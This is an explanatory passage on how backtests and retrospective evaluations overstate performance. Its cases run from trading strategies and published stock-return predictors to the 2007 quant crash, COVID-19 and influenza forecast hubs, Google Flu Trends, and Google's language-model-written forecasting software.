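A weak correlation doesn't prove overfitting, because short records are noisy. Over six months, a measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. Even if the algorithms' true ratios differed widely, with a standard deviation of 1, they would explain only a third of the variation in six-month results. The better evidence of overfitting is that the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose authors had run more backtests, a pattern that selection would produce but noise in the later results would not.

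### What happened to published predictors

Academic researchers search past prices too, and journals favour the searches that succeed. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 company characteristics, such as size or recent price rises, that 80 published studies had linked to later share returns. For most characteristics, they built a portfolio by buying the fifth of shares that should do best according to the original study and selling short the fifth that should do worst. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls.

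| Period | Average length | Return per month | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 27 years | 0.58% | |
| After those data, before publication | 5 years | 0.43% | 26% |
| After publication | 13 years | 0.25% | 58% |

The two dates help separate bias from imitation. If a researcher found a pattern partly by luck, the part of the profit due to luck should disappear as soon as the study's data end, whether or not anyone has read the study. If investors learn of the pattern and trade on it, they raise the prices of the shares to buy and lower the prices of the others, which shrinks the profit, and most of this should happen after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that bias could explain, because some investors see a study before it appears in a journal. The other 32 percentage points are their lower estimate of the effect of publication. Lucas described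 the same behaviour in firms that adapt to a known regularity.

Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced the returns even without publication. To check this, McLean and Pontiff compared published and unpublished predictors in the same month. The decline after publication was 53%, close to the original figure, but the decline before publication rose to 31%. That leaves about 22 points for publication instead of 32. Their 2013 draft, which used 82 predictors, estimated declines of about 10% before publication and 35% after, a gap of 25 points. The estimate of bias changed a lot between versions, while the estimate for publication stayed between 22 and 32 points.

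Other results suggest that investors were responding. Returns after publication were lowest for predictors whose shares were cheap and safe to trade. Trading volume also rose, as did short selling in the predicted direction. These findings would be hard to explain if the original patterns had been pure luck.

In the first 12 months after the original data ended, returns were about as high as before, and they dropped only later. This fits the bias explanation poorly, because any part of the returns that came from luck should have disappeared immediately. The estimate for a single year is noisy, but it suggests that some of the 26% drop may come from early imitation.

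The two results are hard to compare because McLean and Pontiff measured how far the average return fell, while Wiecki and colleagues measured whether the best Quantopian backtests led to the best later results. The average published predictor kept almost three quarters of its return between the end of its original sample and publication, but it had also passed peer review and had 27 years of data on average. Neither study supports assuming that a strategy will earn its backtested return.

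### August 2007

McLean and Pontiff also found that once a predictor was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less with those of unpublished ones. They attribute this to the same investors trading all the published predictors. When many firms hold the same shares for the same reasons, one firm's selling lowers the price and causes losses for the others.

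This appears to have happened in the week of 6 August 2007, when many funds that traded shares by computer model lost heavily within days. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the losses with a simple strategy that each day buys shares that lagged the market the day before and sells short those that beat it. The strategy lost almost 7% over 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained about 6% on 10 August.

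Before trading costs, the same strategy had earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 and only 0.13% a day in 2007. To keep its returns up as the profit shrank, a fund had to borrow and take larger positions. With positions four times as large, the three-day loss would have been about 27%, enough to force many funds to sell before the recovery.

Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses in unrelated markets. The funds' sales pushed prices against firms with similar positions, which then cut their own positions and pushed prices further. The fast recovery supports this account, since prices would not have bounced back so soon if the shares had changed in value. But Khandani and Lo inferred the selling from returns and did not have the funds' trading records.

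A backtest on earlier prices could not have measured this risk well. It assumes that each firm is too small to move the market, which may not hold when fifty firms sell together. The earlier prices also came from years when fewer firms held these positions, before the strategies' success attracted the money that made them dangerous.

### Market-making agents before and during the 2020 crash

AI trading agents face the same selection problem, because their developers also try many settings and keep the best. In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act as market makers. A market maker offers to buy a share slightly below the current price and to sell it slightly above, and earns the difference. It risks accumulating shares whose price then falls. These agents learned by trial and error in a model of the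 market, unlike trading agents built on language models, which may also remember past prices.

Chen and colleagues compared a plain agent with "robust" agents, which learn to do well even if the market behaves worse than the model predicts. Two settings control how large a departure from the model a robust agent prepares for and how it spreads its caution across bad outcomes. For the stress test, Chen and colleagues trained the agents on 144 trading days from 2019. They then chose the settings twice, once by profit and once by Sharpe ratio, using the 48 trading days up to 28 February 2020. They tested the agents on the next 48 trading days, which included the COVID-19 crash.

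| Share | Plain agent's Sharpe ratio | Settings chosen by profit | Settings chosen by Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.87 | 4.55 | 5.52 |
| Tesla | 1.57 | 2.41 | 3.95 |
| McCormick | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| Twilio | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.27 |

For Apple and Tesla, which trade heavily, choosing by profit and choosing by Sharpe ratio both still worked well during the crash. For McCormick, a food company whose shares trade much less, neither improved the Sharpe ratio. For Twilio, a software company with similarly thin trading, choosing by profit turned a loss into a gain, but choosing by Sharpe ratio roughly doubled the loss. In a test on a calmer period in late 2019, choosing by Sharpe ratio had given Twilio's best result.

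Chen and colleagues conclude that the ranking of settings carries over reliably, including in 2020, and that the settings that did best beforehand beat the plain agent in every case. Their figures for McCormick and Twilio contradict the second claim. The Apple result shows that a large change in conditions does not always hurt performance. On Apple, even the plain agent had a higher Sharpe ratio in the crash than in the 2019 test, when it scored 0.58.

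The tests used real prices, but Chen and colleagues calculated how much an agent would have bought or sold with a formula based on how far its offer was from the current price. The study does not model the possibility that, in a crash, the people most eager to sell to a market maker know the price is about to fall further. As with the loans that the lender's officers refused, the missing outcomes have to be assumed. The good results for Apple and Tesla are therefore encouraging about the choice of settings, but they are weak evidence of how much money an agent would have made in March 2020.

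### Overfitting or a changed market

The timing of a strategy's failure should, in principle, help show whether the strategy ever worked. An overfit strategy does worse than its backtest from the first day of live trading, while a sound one does well until the market changes.

Returns are too noisy to show when a strategy stopped working. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 has about a 7% chance of returning zero or less in a given year. With a true ratio of 0.5, the chance is 31%, and it takes about 16 years of returns for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Few firms wait that long, and the market may change more than once in the meantime.

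Records of the research can help more than the returns do. If the firm counted the strategies it tried, it can work out whether luck alone could have produced the winning backtest. It can also rerun the backtest with slightly different settings. CFA Institute's *Would the Backtest Survive a Different Specification?* (2026) advises investors to ask what happens when a manager removes one variable from the model, because managers usually don't show the versions that failed. It cites an experiment in which more than 160 research teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same data, and their answers differed by about as much as the standard errors of the estimates. If a strategy's profit vanishes after a small, reasonable change, overfitting is more likely. But the test is not conclusive, because a strategy that depends on one variable is also badly exposed if other traders discover that variable.

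Data from before the backtest period, or from another country, can provide a further check if nobody used them in the search for a strategy. If the strategy also worked on those data, it probably exploits a real pattern, so a later failure suggests that the market changed. A failure on those data is harder to interpret, because conditions may have been different there too.

Comparing many strategies is a better way to find out why they fall short of their backtests than examining one. McLean and Pontiff could separate the effect of bias from that of imitation because they had 97 predictors with different publication dates, but their estimates apply only to the average predictor. In August 2007, many firms lost money at the same time, which suggests a common cause rather than separate cases of overfitting.

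The firm's next step should depend on why the strategy is losing money. An overfit strategy has no profit to recover, so the firm should drop it. If other traders have competed the profit away, waiting is unlikely to help either. But a strategy caught in a forced sale may recover within days. A fund that closed its positions on 9 August 2007 took the losses and missed the rebound.

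## COVID-19 forecasts in the United States

In April 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, teams from universities, companies and government laboratories submitted forecasts before the outcomes were known. The Hub kept every forecast in a public archive, so teams could not withhold the ones that proved wrong, whereas investment firms seldom publish their failed backtests. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who include the Hub's leaders, counted more than 70 million predictions in the first 18 months.

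### A prospective test with a common format

Teams predicted weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead for each state and the whole country. The Hub added cases in July 2020 and also collected forecasts of hospital admissions. Teams could use any method, but they had to submit their forecasts as a list of quantiles. A 97.5% quantile of 13,000 cases means the team sees a 97.5% chance of 13,000 cases or fewer. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles together form a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time.

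The Hub compared every team's forecasts with a naive baseline, which predicts that the latest weekly count will continue. The baseline's range reflects how much past counts changed from week to week.

The Hub also combined the teams' forecasts into an ensemble, which the CDC published. At first the ensemble used the mean of the submissions. In July 2020 the Hub switched to the median at each quantile because software errors and bad data sometimes produced absurd forecasts (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*). For example, if five teams put a quantile at 11,000, 12,000, 13,000, 15,000 and 900,000 cases, the mean is 190,200 and the median is 13,000.

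The counts kept changing after teams had submitted their forecasts. In mid-February 2021, Ohio's data showed a large spike in deaths. A week later, the revised data spread those deaths over earlier dates. Some models had already extrapolated from the spike and produced extreme forecasts.

### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is a poor score, because a team could reach 100% by always predicting between zero and a billion cases. The Hub's main measure, the weighted interval score (WIS), also penalises width. For a single 95% interval, the calculation is:

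**score = 0.05 × width of the interval + 2 × distance from the interval to the outcome**

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. Suppose one team forecasts 8,000 to 13,000 cases and another forecasts 4,000 to 22,000:

| 95% interval | Score if there are 12,000 cases | Score if there are 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 to 13,000 | 250 | 14,250 |
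| 4,000 to 22,000 | 900 | 900 |

The narrow range scores better in an ordinary week and much worse in a surge. If weeks with 20,000 cases occur more often than about one in 22, the wide range has the better average score.

The full WIS repeats this calculation for each interval in the forecast, using 0.2 instead of 0.05 for an 80% interval, and adds up the results. It then adds the distance between the median forecast and the outcome, and divides the total by the number of quantiles. A team gets its best expected score by reporting the range it believes in. Because scores rise with the number of cases, evaluators usually divide a model's WIS by the baseline's. A relative WIS of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline.

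### Case forecasts during surges

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams submitted from August 2020 to December 2021. About 97% of these were for individual counties, and all came from one pandemic, so the number of independent tests is far smaller than 9.7 million.

At state level, only 7 of 22 teams' models beat the baseline. Most models' prediction intervals were too narrow. Only one model's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at national, state and county level, and the worst model's contained 23%.

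Coverage was lowest when cases were rising fast. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals for states contained fewer than half. The CDC posted its last case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. At every horizon, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places.

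Forecasts were generally too low while cases rose and too high while they fell. Teams predicted increases most often around the peak, when cases were about to stop rising. The baseline, which always predicts no change, outscored most teams during rises and falls because its ranges were wider. Only three of the 26 models in the evaluation assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. Bad data do not seem to explain the failures, since Lopez and colleagues found much the same pattern after removing weeks with revised or outlying counts.

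The model with the best coverage, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models using weights its team chose by hand each week. It had the best record by most measures, but the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, just before the Delta wave, so we cannot tell from its record how accurate it would have been during Delta or Omicron.

Judging forecasts only by their performance in surges can be unfair. If a perfect 95% interval misses in 5 weeks out of 100, its coverage in those 5 weeks alone is zero. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, warn that such a test could reward models that constantly predict dramatic change. States also tend to surge together, so one bad week can produce dozens of misses. But Reich and colleagues found low coverage for several weeks in a row and in several separate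 waves. This clustering, which also appeared in the banks' exceptions, is hard to attribute to bad luck.

### Why deaths were easier

Death forecasts were more reliable than case forecasts at longer horizons. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models of deaths from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's, and its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes. Reich and colleagues found that the ensemble's interval coverage one week ahead was between 89% and 92% for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Four weeks ahead, it was 88% for deaths but below 80% for cases.

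Deaths were easier to forecast than cases mainly because reported cases rise before deaths do. Suppose one in 100 reported cases ends in death about three weeks later. A state with 50,000 new cases this week can expect about 500 deaths in three weeks, even if infections start falling tomorrow. Forecasters had no equally clear early signal for cases. This also helps explain why the ensemble's advantage over the baseline grew at longer horizons for deaths, from 33% at one week to 47% at four, but shrank for cases.

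Models also tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. The evaluation ended before Omicron, when the case forecasts did worst.

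Death forecasts are less useful for a quick response, because by the time deaths are predictable, the infections that cause them have already happened.

### The Hub withdraws its longer forecasts

On 6 September 2021 the Hub shortened the case forecasts in its official ensemble from four weeks to two. By 27 September it had cut them to one week and dropped forecasts of hospital admissions beyond 14 days. It kept the four-week death forecasts.

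Reich and colleagues explained the decision with an informal rule. A type of forecast was reliable enough to publish only if its 95% intervals never contained fewer than half of the outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. They acknowledged that they chose this rule after looking at the results. They also checked whether the forecasts consistently beat the baseline, since very wide intervals would pass the coverage rule.

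The longer forecasts had sometimes looked accurate for many months before failing for weeks. Reich and colleagues therefore wanted to see accurate forecasts through the rise and fall of another wave before restoring the longer ones. This was sensible because more calm months would have shown little about how the forecasts would perform in the next surge. The Hub kept producing the longer forecasts for research, so its record of failures stayed complete, unlike the count of bank exceptions from March 2020.

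The rule could not guarantee that the remaining forecasts would stay reliable. The CDC kept the one-week case forecasts after the September cuts, but they failed in most places when Omicron arrived in December, and the CDC then stopped posting any case forecasts.

### Weighting models by past accuracy

Some teams had much better records than others, so it seems reasonable to give them more weight in the ensemble. Ray and colleagues tested this idea against the equal median. Each week, they took the ten models with the lowest relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and set their weights in proportion to:

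**e^(−θ × relative WIS)**

If θ is zero, all ten models get equal weight. If θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of one that matches the baseline. Each week, Ray and colleagues set θ to the value that would have worked best over the same 12 weeks. They used point-in-time data throughout, because later revisions can change which models appear to have done well.

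While researchers were developing a weighted ensemble of forecasts, up to April 2021, it beat an equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. They fixed its settings on 3 May 2021 and tested it on new forecasts until March 2022. The weighted ensemble still did better for deaths in nearly every week, but it did worse for cases.

Past scores were a useful guide for forecasting deaths, because a few models did well month after month. They were less useful for cases, because the best model kept changing. In July 2021, the model Karlen-pypm was the only one to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best scores. It then predicted that growth would continue, and a few weeks later it had the worst scores. The weighted ensemble was giving it more weight just as its accuracy fell sharply. The same thing happened with JHUAPL-Bucky during the Omicron wave.

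When Ray and colleagues reran the case forecasts with each model's weight limited to 20% or 30%, the scores improved greatly near the peaks. This evidence is weaker than the rest because they tried the limits after seeing the failures. The Hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. In Europe, weighting also did worse than the equally weighted median, for both cases and deaths. Many European teams forecast only a few countries, so choosing the top ten models sometimes left a country with very few models.

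Influenza forecasts show a similar instability. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, reconstructed weighted ensembles for three US seasons, using forecasts that teams had submitted at the time. The table shows their errors for national hospital admissions, with the equal median set to 1:

| Weighted ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
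|---|---|---|---|
| Median, past 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, past 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, past 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, past 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, past 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, past 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

No method beat the equal median in all three seasons. The best method of 2023–24 was the worst of 2024–25, and the best method of 2024–25 would have more than doubled the error in 2022–23. For individual states, however, the median weighted by the past two weeks beat the equal median every season, by 3% to 13%. Frutos and colleagues still suggest keeping the equal median until an alternative does better more consistently.

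### Projections with stated assumptions

More than a few weeks ahead, the course of an epidemic depends heavily on new variants, policy and behaviour. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, therefore stated its assumptions and projected what would happen if they held. A typical round had four scenarios, which combined two versions of each of two assumptions, such as whether regulators authorised vaccines for children and how easily a new variant spread. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the next three to twelve months.

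A scenario projection can miss because its assumptions were wrong or because the models were wrong despite correct assumptions. To separate the two, the Scenario Modeling Hub's evaluation excluded the weeks after an unforeseen variant had become dominant and used only the scenarios closest to what happened. In the remaining weeks, the combined models' 95% intervals contained 79% of case counts, compared with 40% for the median individual model. The intervals were therefore too narrow even when the assumptions were roughly right, though combining the models helped a lot.

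Unforeseen variants made the assumptions out of date in 7 of the 14 rounds that the Scenario Modeling Hub published, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Teams usually needed about five weeks between agreeing on the scenarios and releasing the results. Omicron emerged during that gap in round 10, so the hub never released that round.

The next two rounds based their assumptions about Omicron on early data from South Africa. Their projections of cases and hospital admissions were more accurate than the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts, even though they extended much further ahead. By contrast, two rounds in 2021 missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though they had included a realistic range for how easily Delta spread. Protection from vaccines had faded faster than expected, and people had changed their behaviour as cases fell in early summer.

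When a projection's assumptions are stated, users can tell when to stop trusting it. The comparison between scenarios still cannot be tested, because no one observes how the epidemic would have gone under the other conditions, just as a lender does not observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The CDC still uses scenarios for seasonal planning. In August 2025 it projected COVID-19 hospital admissions for the coming winter with and without a new variant that could partly evade immunity. According to the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the projections put the peak within about a week of the right date but overestimated its size. The CDC had expected a peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, but the actual peak was 2.0. No such variant became dominant, but the CDC also lists possible causes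 of the overestimate that the two scenarios did not distinguish, including immunity from a large summer wave and less testing.

### Turning points in recent seasons

Evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 show good average coverage in several countries, but little sign that forecasters have solved the problem of turning points. In England, forecasts for the winter of 2024–25 often came close to the intended 90% coverage, but *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that coverage of influenza admissions dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected. A European ensemble beat its baseline in most countries over two winters, but *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) found that its prediction ranges still tended to be too narrow and that it performed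 worse in certain weeks.

New Zealand's forecasts had the opposite fault, as their ranges were too wide. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the 95% intervals for influenza four weeks ahead contained 99.6% of outcomes. Near the peak, the range was very wide and the forecast somewhat too high. Wide ranges are less misleading than narrow ones that miss the outcome, but a hospital can't do much with a forecast that covers almost every possibility.

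The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the 2024–25 season by phase in its *season summary 2025*. It found that influenza forecasts had about twice as much error around the peak as before or after it. Part of that gap arises because WIS rises with the count, but Delphi's models and the better models from other teams also predicted the decline too early. For COVID-19, error varied less between phases, but many states had no clear winter wave that season, which made it an easier test than 2021.

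Delphi also measured how much backtesting on revised data can overstate a model's accuracy. An influenza model using the final hospital figures scored about 20% better than the same model using the figures available at the time. For COVID-19, the difference was negligible.

Some newer methods appear to beat the Hub's record. In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated epidemics and data from other respiratory diseases, without any COVID-19 data. Over the period that Lopez and colleagues had studied, four of their eight model versions had a lower relative WIS than the Hub ensemble's 0.81. The 95% prediction intervals of all eight versions covered between 84% and 88% of outcomes, compared with 80% for the ensemble.

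The Hub's teams made their forecasts in real time, whereas Osthus and colleagues used final case counts and designed their simulations after the pandemic. They acknowledge that their knowledge of COVID-19 may have influenced the design, and that the comparison with the Hub was not strictly head-to-head. Adding data on each variant improved the forecasts mainly when cases were falling or about to fall, and helped little when they were rising. Reporting delays would have prevented forecasters from using those data in real time.

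*Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* describes a backtest of a related method that was fairer because it used the case counts available on each forecast date. The method's coverage was close to the intended level overall, but an overall figure can hide a run of misses during a surge. The Forecast Hub still collects forecasts of hospital admissions every week, and its ensemble is now also a benchmark for AI-written forecasting software, as in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. Developers of any of these methods can therefore put live forecasts on record before the next large wave.

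## Google Flu Trends and AI-written disease forecasts

Researchers designed most of the Forecast Hub's models themselves. Google has twice automated part of that job. For Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, a computer picked the web searches that best tracked past flu seasons. In 2025, Google researchers introduced a system in which a language model writes the forecasting software. Both looked good on past data. Flu Trends became inaccurate within months of its launch and again from 2011. The newer system's backtest overstated its advantage, but the system then did well in a season of live forecasts.

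### How Flu Trends chose its search terms

Each week the CDC estimates the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, using reports from a network of clinics. While Flu Trends was running, these figures usually arrived about two weeks late. Google wanted to fill the gap by estimating the same share from the current week's searches. Flu Trends therefore estimated current illness rather than forecasting it, but testing it on past data raised the same problems as testing a forecast does.

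Ginsberg and colleagues, who built the model, started with weekly counts of 50 million common searches. They looked for the searches whose history best matched the CDC's figures, combined the best 45, and fitted a line:

**log-odds of a flu-like visit = a + b × log-odds of a flu-related search**

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If b is 1, doubling the odds that a search is about flu doubles the odds that a visit is for flu, so an estimate of 3% of visits would rise to about 5.8%. The estimate rises by the same amount whether people search because they are ill, because they watched the news or because the search engine suggested the search.

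The team held back one flu season to test the model, which matched the CDC's figures about as well in that season as in the seasons used to fit it. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), who worked at Google and the CDC, took this as a sign that the model was not overfit.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, thought overfitting was very likely because Google's team had matched 50 million searches to only 1,152 data points. Those counts alone aren't enough to show overfitting. If the points had been independent and the searches pure noise, the best of the 50 million would have had a correlation of only about 0.16 with the CDC's figures, compared with about 0.9 for the finished model. But the points came from several regions over about four winters, so they were far from independent, and any search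 that rose every winter would match the flu data. Searches about high school basketball matched so well that the developers removed them by hand. Lazer and colleagues called the model "part flu detector, part winter detector". Testing the model on the held-back season could not reveal this, because that season was another ordinary winter.

### The 2009 pandemic

A new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States in the spring of 2009, when flu is normally rare. Cook and colleagues compared the original model, and an updated one that Google released that September, with the CDC's figures. Errors are root mean square errors, in percentage points of all visits:

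| Period | Original model: correlation | Original model: error | Updated model: correlation | Updated model: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic, from 2003 | 0.91 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| First wave, March–August 2009 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Second wave, August–December 2009 | 0.92 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| Both waves together | 0.91 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The original model missed the first wave almost entirely. Across both waves, its correlation was as high as before the pandemic, even though its error had tripled. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so a model that always gives half the true figure has a perfect correlation of 1. The comparison also leaves out two weeks of intense media coverage in late April and early May, which probably makes both models look more accurate than they were.

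The original model underestimated flu mainly because of the searches it relied on. Almost half of its search volume was for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and during the pandemic people made fewer of these searches than the level of illness implied. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still closely tracked the CDC's figures, but symptom searches made up only 8% of the volume. The CDC's figures may have shifted too, since people with mild symptoms seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic.

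The link between bronchitis searches and flu seems to have been real, but only for winter flu. A coincidental link would probably have failed in the held-back season. The team had no data on any other kind of flu, and removing more odd search terms would not have solved that problem.

For the updated model, Google added data from the pandemic up to mid-September. About 69% of the search volume in the model concerned symptoms. The model's excellent results for the first wave mean little because Google had fitted it to that wave. The second wave is a better test, although the fitting data included its first six weeks. Cook and colleagues wrote that fitting a model to both seasonal and pandemic flu gave them "added confidence" in its future estimates.

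### Two years of overestimates

Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point the following winter they were more than double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple model using only the time of year and the CDC's delayed figures had an average error 36% lower than that of Flu Trends.

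Google had planned to update the model every year, but according to Lazer and colleagues, the 2009 version ran with few changes until October 2013. Errors from overfitting should have appeared as soon as the model was in use, but the long run of overestimates began almost two years after release, which suggests that conditions had changed.

Google had changed its search engine in the meantime. In June 2011 it reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Either change could have increased flu searches even if flu cases had not risen. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors.

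A more common explanation was that alarming news stories had led healthy people to search for flu. This may have contributed to the errors in the winter of 2012–13, but it doesn't explain why they lasted two years, and earlier flu scares hadn't caused similar errors. The evidence that the search engine was responsible is still indirect, because Google never published the 45 search terms and Lazer and colleagues had to look for similar ones with a public tool.

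A better backtest in 2009 could not have included search features that didn't exist yet. But the errors were easy to detect once the model was running, because the CDC's figures arrived a couple of weeks later and one week's error helped predict the next. When Lazer and colleagues combined Flu Trends estimates with the CDC's delayed figures and corrected for recent errors, the average error fell by about half. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of online tools for tracking outbreaks.

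### A language model that writes forecasting code

Aygün and colleagues at Google built the newer system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which they describe in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. They give a language model a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, and it writes a program. ERA runs the program and scores its forecasts, then picks one of the programs written so far for the language model to modify. It tends to pick programs with high scores but also returns to ones it has rarely built on, so it can abandon a series of changes that has stopped raising the score. In the COVID-19 tests, each search produced 2,000 programs.

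The best of 2,000 programs will look better than it is, just like the best of 1,000 trading strategies. Aygün and colleagues therefore chose programs on one block of weeks and tested them on the next. The dates from one of their experiments show the arrangement:

| Block | Forecast dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | August 2020 to mid-February 2025 | Fit each program |
| Validation | 22 February to 29 March 2025 | Score the programs and keep the best |
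| Test | 5 to 19 April 2025 | Compare the winner with the Hub's ensemble |

For the main result, they moved the blocks forward through the 2024–25 season and ran a new search each time, always with a six-week validation block. This rolling-origin test repeats the choice of model at every step, so it tests the whole procedure rather than one program that may have done well by chance. The programs forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Their average weighted interval score was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the 29.1 scored by the Hub's official ensemble.

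Another widely quoted result from the experiment in the table is that 14 AI-written strategies beat the ensemble. Ten of them were hybrids. For each hybrid, a language model compared two existing forecasting methods, and ERA searched for a program that combined their strengths. Some of the best combined the usual level for the time of year with a model that reacts to recent data. But the test covered only three weekly forecast dates, all in April, so it is much weaker evidence than the full-season test.

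Aygün and colleagues kept the dates in the right order, but they used a single download from 1 May 2025 for the whole season instead of the data available on each date. They acknowledged that this ignored any differences from what forecasters had seen at the time.

### A first report of 80 and a final figure of 100

Hospitals often report late. One weekly update of CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* lists 33 states and territories where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week.

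Suppose a state's hospitals admitted 90 COVID-19 patients last week and 100 this week, and will admit 110 next week. Some hospitals are late, so the first report for this week is 80. A forecaster working live sees a fall from 90 to 80. A researcher who downloads the data in May sees a rise from 90 to 100. Here is how two simple rules do with each version:

| Rule | Live forecast | Live error | Backtest forecast | Backtest error |
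|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week will equal this week | 80 | 30 | 100 | 10 |
| The latest change will continue | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0 |

Both rules look better in the backtest than in live use. The second rule is worse in live use but perfect on the final data, so a researcher who used the backtest to choose between them would pick the wrong one. An automated search repeats this risk 2,000 times. If it scores programs on final data, it will tend to favour those that rely on the latest figure, which is the figure most likely to be wrong in live use.

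The same leak distorts comparisons with other forecasters. A Hub team that uses the first rule live gets an error of 30. A researcher who later runs the same rule on the final data gets an error of 10, and so appears to have forecast with two thirds less error than the team.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, looked for this effect in ERA's COVID-19 results, using forecasts that Aygün and colleagues shared. They divided about 1,430 combinations of state and week into five groups, according to how much the latest figure available to live forecasters later changed. In each group they divided ERA's average score by the ensemble's, so a figure below 1 means ERA did better:

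| Later change in the latest figure | Share of cases | ERA's score relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All cases | | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate where the first reported figure was barely revised. ERA's advantage was by far the largest in the nine cases with the largest revisions, where the ensemble's average score was 189 and ERA's was 88. These nine cases accounted for a fifth of ERA's total advantage. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holidays had disrupted reporting, accounted for 28%, though the two sets may overlap.

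Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the improvement, and their figures are strong evidence that it explains most. ERA was still 8% better where the latest figure changed by only 1% to 5%, and such small revisions don't obviously explain that advantage. Hospitals may also have revised earlier weeks in those cases, which the grouping ignores. When Bracher and Funk grouped the cases by the number of admissions added or removed, ERA's advantage was only 2% across the 61% of cases that changed by ten or fewer. The groups also contain different states and weeks, so they may differ in other ways. Rerunning ERA's entire search on point-in-time data would settle the question.

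The size of the leak probably depends on the model as well as the data. Revised data made Delphi's influenza model look more accurate than it was, but made almost no difference for COVID-19. A model that reacts strongly to the latest figure benefits more when that figure has been corrected.

Bracher and Funk re-examined only the season-long COVID-19 comparison. They did not recalculate the result for the 14 strategies, which came from the same kind of data, or any of ERA's tests in other fields. They still find it impressive that a program can match the ensemble without a team of epidemiologists. They warn that other studies using the Hub's archives often make the same mistake and mention it only as a limitation.

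### Live and final estimates in New Zealand

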